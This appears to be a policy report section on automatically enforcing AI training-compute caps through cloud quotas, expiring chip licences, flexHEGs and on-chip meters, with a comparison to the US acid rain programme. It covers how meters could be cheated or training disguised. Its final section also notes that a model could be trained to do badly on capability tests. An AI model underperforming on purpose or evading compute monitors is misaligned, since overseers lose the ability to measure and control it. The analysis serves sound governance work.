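Software or hardware enforces an automated limit without a human decision in each case, like a prepaid phone plan that blocks calls when the credit runs out. A meter takes a reading, a program compares it with the limit, and an action follows. For a compute cap, the meter might count a training run's operations and the action might be to pause the run. A person can review the result if someone objects.

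Cure periods exist partly because people take days to notice a breach and decide what to do. An automated limit can respond within seconds, which removes much of that reason, but it also acts before anyone has checked whether the meter reading was correct.

### Three designs

With a **hard stop**, the run pauses as soon as a meter reading reaches the limit. Any overshoot depends on how accurate the meter is and how often it takes a reading. On the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier calculations, the run could go 1.4% past a cap of 10^25 FLOP with hourly readings, but less than 0.001% past it with readings every second. The system should save the model before it stops, or a small counting error could destroy days of work.

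The second design gives a **warning before the stop**, so the developer can check the reading or wind the run down. A warning at a fixed percentage of the cap gives very unequal notice. At 80%, the 2,048-chip cluster would have about four weeks left and the 100,000-chip cluster 14 hours. A warning 48 hours before the projected crossing would be fairer, though the 100,000-chip cluster would receive it after using only about a third of the cap.

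Under the third design, **settlement afterwards**, the activity continues past the limit, and the operator later offsets the excess or pays an automatic penalty. This never interrupts work, but it makes sense only if the operator can offset the excess.

### How the AI versions would work

Cloud providers can already refuse a customer more chips or suspend its account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how ready they are and lists this one as deployable today. It also describes a proposal for providers to track each customer's chip-hours and give warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code.

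Chip-hours are a crude measure of compute, however. H100s working with 16-bit numbers at 60% utilisation take about 4.7 million chip-hours to perform 10^25 FLOP. A provider that set its quota at that level would stop a customer running at 40% utilisation after 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The customer could also move to another provider, and the quota wouldn't cover chips that a developer owns.

A licence on the chip would cover those too. The chip would need a cryptographically signed permission to keep working and would slow down or stop when the permission expired. In one design, it would fall to 1% of its normal performance, but at that rate the 100,000-chip cluster could still add computation equal to about 10% of a 10^25 FLOP cap in 30 days.

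Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that an expiring licence is the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely, because the chip's owner can block any shutdown message. But the length of the licence is then a hidden grace period. If a regulator renewed a 30-day licence the day before a breach, the largest cluster could exceed the cap about tenfold before the licence expired. A licence for a set number of operations would avoid this.

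Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious system, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Each time a chip contributed to a model, its second processor would issue a signed "receipt" for the operations used. The system would add up the receipts from all the chips, back to the start of training, and block any operation that would take the total over the cap.

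The chips would need regular updates, perhaps every three months, and would stop working without them. A regulator that lowered a cap might therefore wait up to three months for the new cap to reach every chip, unless it had already shortened the update interval.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEGs can work, but Al Ramiah and colleagues call them conceptual and would pursue simpler chip licences in parallel. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread, which means the early 2030s at best. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

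| Mechanism | What happens at the limit | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud quota | The provider refuses further use | Deployable now |
| Expiring chip licence | The chip slows down or stops | Needs research and development |
| FlexHEG | The chip blocks the next operation | Needs research and development |

Treaty proposals already rely on such mechanisms. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four include kill switches and three include expiring licences.

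### What a meter can and cannot measure

Existing chips contain counters that show how busy their arithmetic units are. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) tested these counters at Nvidia, which uses them to find wasted computing time. Over about a month of training on 6,144 chips, the counters matched the software's estimate of utilisation to within one percentage point on average.

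Smaller jobs gave worse results. On one 288-chip job, the software reported 54% utilisation, while the counters showed 26%. The software's formula left out a step that shrinks the data before most of the processing, so it counted roughly three times the real amount of arithmetic. A hard stop at 10^25 FLOP based on that formula would have halted the run at about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. After the correction, the software reported 18%, so the counters read about 39% higher.

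Part of such a gap comes from padding. Chips multiply tables of numbers in blocks of fixed size and fill any empty space with zeros. For large tables with convenient dimensions, Pedersen and colleagues found that this added 2–3% to the arithmetic on average and about 9% at most. A law would have to specify whether padding counts. If it doesn't count, a meter that includes it will stop runs before they reach the legal limit, which inconveniences the developer but is safe for everyone else.

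An undercount is more dangerous. The counters show how busy the chip is but not which number format it uses. A meter calibrated for 16-bit numbers would miss half the compute in an 8-bit run, so it would need to record the format as well.

The counters also come from a machine that the developer controls. They were designed for debugging, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls them the weakest basis for a meter that someone might try to cheat. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that current chips offer little trustworthy data and that a well-resourced owner can modify them.

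It is also useful to know whether a job is AI training, since someone might disguise a training run as a weather simulation. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses nine basic readings, such as power draw and temperature, taken once a second. Collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chip, whereas a more detailed profiling tool added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time.

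Earlier classifiers have identified training correctly 95% of the time on cooperative systems. That would be good enough for a warning but not for an automatic stop. Suppose ten of 1,000 jobs are forbidden training runs, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time on both forbidden and permitted jobs. It will flag nine or ten of the forbidden runs and about 50 permitted jobs, so about five out of six stops would be mistakes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no systematic test of such classifiers against people trying to evade them, and no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power use.

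### Settling afterwards: the US acid rain programme

The best-known example of settlement is the American programme to reduce acid rain, which has capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants since 1995. The government issues a limited number of allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. Plants can buy and sell allowances or save them for later years.

Plants monitor their emissions throughout the year, and under eCFR's *Standard requirements* those measurements determine whether they have complied. A plant can emit before it holds enough allowances, as long as it obtains the rest by a deadline in the following year. It breaks the rule only if it is still short when the deadline passes, so the extra time comes before any breach, whereas a cure period would come after one.

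Suppose a plant emits 10,000 tons in a year and holds 9,900 allowances. It can still comply by buying another 100 by the deadline. Otherwise, it must pay a penalty for each of the 100 tons without waiting for a bill. The law set the penalty at $2,000 a ton, adjusted for inflation. PolicyRisk's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants* (2025) puts the 2026 penalty at about $5,200 a ton, so this plant would owe about $520,000.

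It would also have to give up 100 allowances to offset the excess. EPA's *40 CFR Part 77 Excess Emissions* (2015), which reproduces the rules as they stood in 2000, gives the plant 60 days from the end of the year to propose how. EPA would normally approve an immediate deduction without further review. The plant could ask to postpone the deduction only by showing that it would make the electricity supply less reliable. The penalty is therefore nearly automatic, but officials can still delay the deduction to protect people who depend on the plant.

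According to EPA's *Program Compliance and Market Activity*, every facility in the programme held enough allowances in 2022. This shows that meters and automatic penalties can work together at scale, but it is weaker evidence that the penalty deters anyone. In EPA's *2024 SO2 Allowance Auction*, allowances sold for two cents each. At that price, the plant in the example could have covered its shortfall for $2, so it would have had little reason to risk even a small penalty.

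Settlement works for sulphur dioxide because the harm depends mostly on the total amount in the air. If one plant emits an extra ton and later gives up an allowance, someone must emit a ton less, and the total over time stays the same. This repairs most of the damage, but not all of it, because it also matters where and when the acid falls.

With a compute cap on a single model, however, settling afterwards leaves the risk in place. If Tarnwick, the invented developer, trains one model 10^24 FLOP over the cap and the next 10^24 FLOP under it, the average meets the cap. But neither the smaller second model nor a fine makes the first model less capable, and anyone with access can still misuse it.

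Settling afterwards would suit an annual limit on a company's total computing, perhaps one meant to restrict electricity use. The company could offset this year's excess by using less of next year's allowance. The rules would still need a separate cap on individual models, since the company might have used the whole excess on one dangerous training run.

### A safety margin instead of a grace period

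A developer can allow for an imperfect meter by stopping before the limit:

highest safe reading = cap ÷ (1 + largest possible undercount)

If true compute may exceed the meter reading by up to 10%, a run under a 10^25 FLOP cap should stop when the meter shows about 9.09 × 10^24, so that the true total stays just under the cap even at the maximum error. On the 100,000-chip cluster, this margin shortens the run by about six hours. At the earlier estimate of $1.7 million a day for idle chips, the lost time would cost roughly $450,000, or less if the chips have other work.

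The table shows how much training time each cluster would lose, assuming H100s at 40% utilisation as before. The 30% column uses the European Commission's tolerance for compute estimates.

| Cluster | 10% possible undercount | 30% possible undercount |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 chips | 13 days | 33 days |
| 16,384 chips | 39 hours | 4 days |
| 100,000 chips | 6 hours | 16 hours |

The smaller clusters lose more time, but every developer gives up the same amount of compute. That makes a margin fairer than a grace period measured in days, which lets the largest cluster overshoot furthest. A margin also rewards developers for using better meters. A developer that could show that its meter never read more than 5% low could safely continue to 9.52 × 10^24 FLOP.

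Developers might object that the margin lowers the cap for everyone, including those whose meters are accurate. This objection is fair if lawmakers have already set the cap low to allow for measurement errors, because the margin then allows for the same errors again. Lawmakers should specify whether the cap or the margin contains the allowance.

A margin protects only against errors of a known size. The 10% figure is an assumption, and it would not cover a meter that misread the number format or missed a whole stage of training. An independent tester would have to check each type of meter before a regulator could rely on it.

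### Whether cure periods and self-reporting suit automated limits

A short cure period does not suit an automated compute cap, because the system can stop the run before it reaches the limit and no one can remove the effect of excess compute from the model afterwards. A cure period does suit the duties around the cap, such as keeping records and repairing meters. Self-reporting is useful mainly for what the meter misses. These are inferences, because no AI law has yet combined an automated cap with a cure period or a self-reporting rule.

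Late paperwork is the easiest case for leniency. Suppose Tarnwick's run stays well under the cap, but the company files its meter's calibration certificate ten days late. Sending the certificate fixes the problem completely, so a cure period of two to four weeks would do little harm. Self-reporting adds almost nothing because the regulator's computer can detect that the certificate is missing. A small automatic late fee would discourage developers from treating the extra weeks as the real deadline.

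A faulty meter needs more care because a run might pass the cap undetected. The developer may be the only one who knows about the fault, so the law should reward it for reporting promptly. The developer could have a few days to repair the meter, provided it pauses the run or has a second meter working.

The regulator also has to estimate the compute that went unrecorded. If the meter on the largest cluster failed for six hours, the chips would have performed about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation and 1.3 × 10^24 at 60%. The regulator should count the higher figure against the developer's allowance unless the developer can prove a lower one. Leaving a meter broken would then use up allowance, so the developer would have no reason to delay the repair.

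An accidental overrun should be rare if the meter works and has a proper margin. It could still happen if a developer forgot to include an earlier stage of training done on other chips. The developer should not train, use or release the model until the regulator decides what to do with it. But reporting the overrun promptly can justify a much lower fine, especially if the meter could not have detected the missing stage. As under EPA's Audit Policy, the fine would not be reduced for a breach that the meter reported automatically.

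A deliberate overrun deserves no cure period, and someone who has disabled a meter or moved work to unregistered chips is unlikely to report it. Such runs may be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find facilities with more than about 10,000 H100s but may miss smaller ones. A cluster of about 10,000 unregistered H100s would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days at 40% utilisation, and an automated limit on registered chips would not affect it.

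### Wrongful stops and appeals

Automatic stops will sometimes be wrong. The meter may overcount, or the program may attribute another team's work to the run. Wrongly pausing a run mostly wastes time and money, but wrongly disabling a chip could interrupt a service that a hospital uses, and even an hour's interruption there could be serious. The system should therefore stop only the run in question, not the developer's other work.

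An appeal has to be fast to be useful. Waiting six weeks for a hearing would cost the operator of the largest cluster about $70 million in idle chips, more than many fines. It would be better to keep the run paused while a technical reviewer compares the meter reading with a second source, such as the provider's record of chip-hours, and answers within a day. The developer could take a legal dispute to a court or tribunal later and claim compensation if the stop was wrong. Some checks can be even faster. OpenAI's rule gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

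The licensing system could also fail. If chips needed a new licence every day, a one-day fault at the licensing office could shut down every data centre that relied on it. Seven-day licences would keep the chips running through the fault, but a refusal to renew would take up to a week to have any effect, and the largest cluster could perform 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. A regulator could combine a longer licence with a strict count of operations on the chip, which would let lawful work continue during a fault while still preventing runs over the cap.

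A government could also abuse the power to switch off chips, for instance by refusing licences to a political opponent or another country. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several states to approve any change to the rules. They also suggest letting a chip with an expired licence fall back on a basic set of permitted uses, such as small jobs and models already approved as safe. This fallback would protect ordinary users, but a loophole in rules that nobody can revoke would be hard to fix.

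### Why capability thresholds resist automation

FlexHEGs could in principle test a model at regular intervals and block further training if its score passed a limit. The serious obstacle, according to Petrie and colleagues, is that a developer could train the model to do badly on the test. Preventing this is a very difficult open problem. A low score may therefore mean only that the model did not show what it can do. A count of training operations does not have this weakness, because it does not depend on how the model performs.

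Even an honestly run test needs someone to interpret the results. In the biology test described earlier, GPT-6 Astra scored below or above OpenAI's warning level depending on how the company counted the model's refusals. An automatic limit at that level would have let training continue under one method and stopped it under the other.

The danger may also depend on facts that no chip can detect. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching a computer system for weaknesses. The calculations look the same whether the user wants to fix the weaknesses or exploit them.

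Software can still enforce the testing schedule. It could pause training if the developer missed a required test or a score passed the warning level, and people would then decide whether the model was over the threshold. They would need a deadline, because a developer with a harmless model should not have to wait indefinitely. If they could not decide in time, the run should stay paused while they did more tests, since a missed deadline is no evidence that the model is safe.
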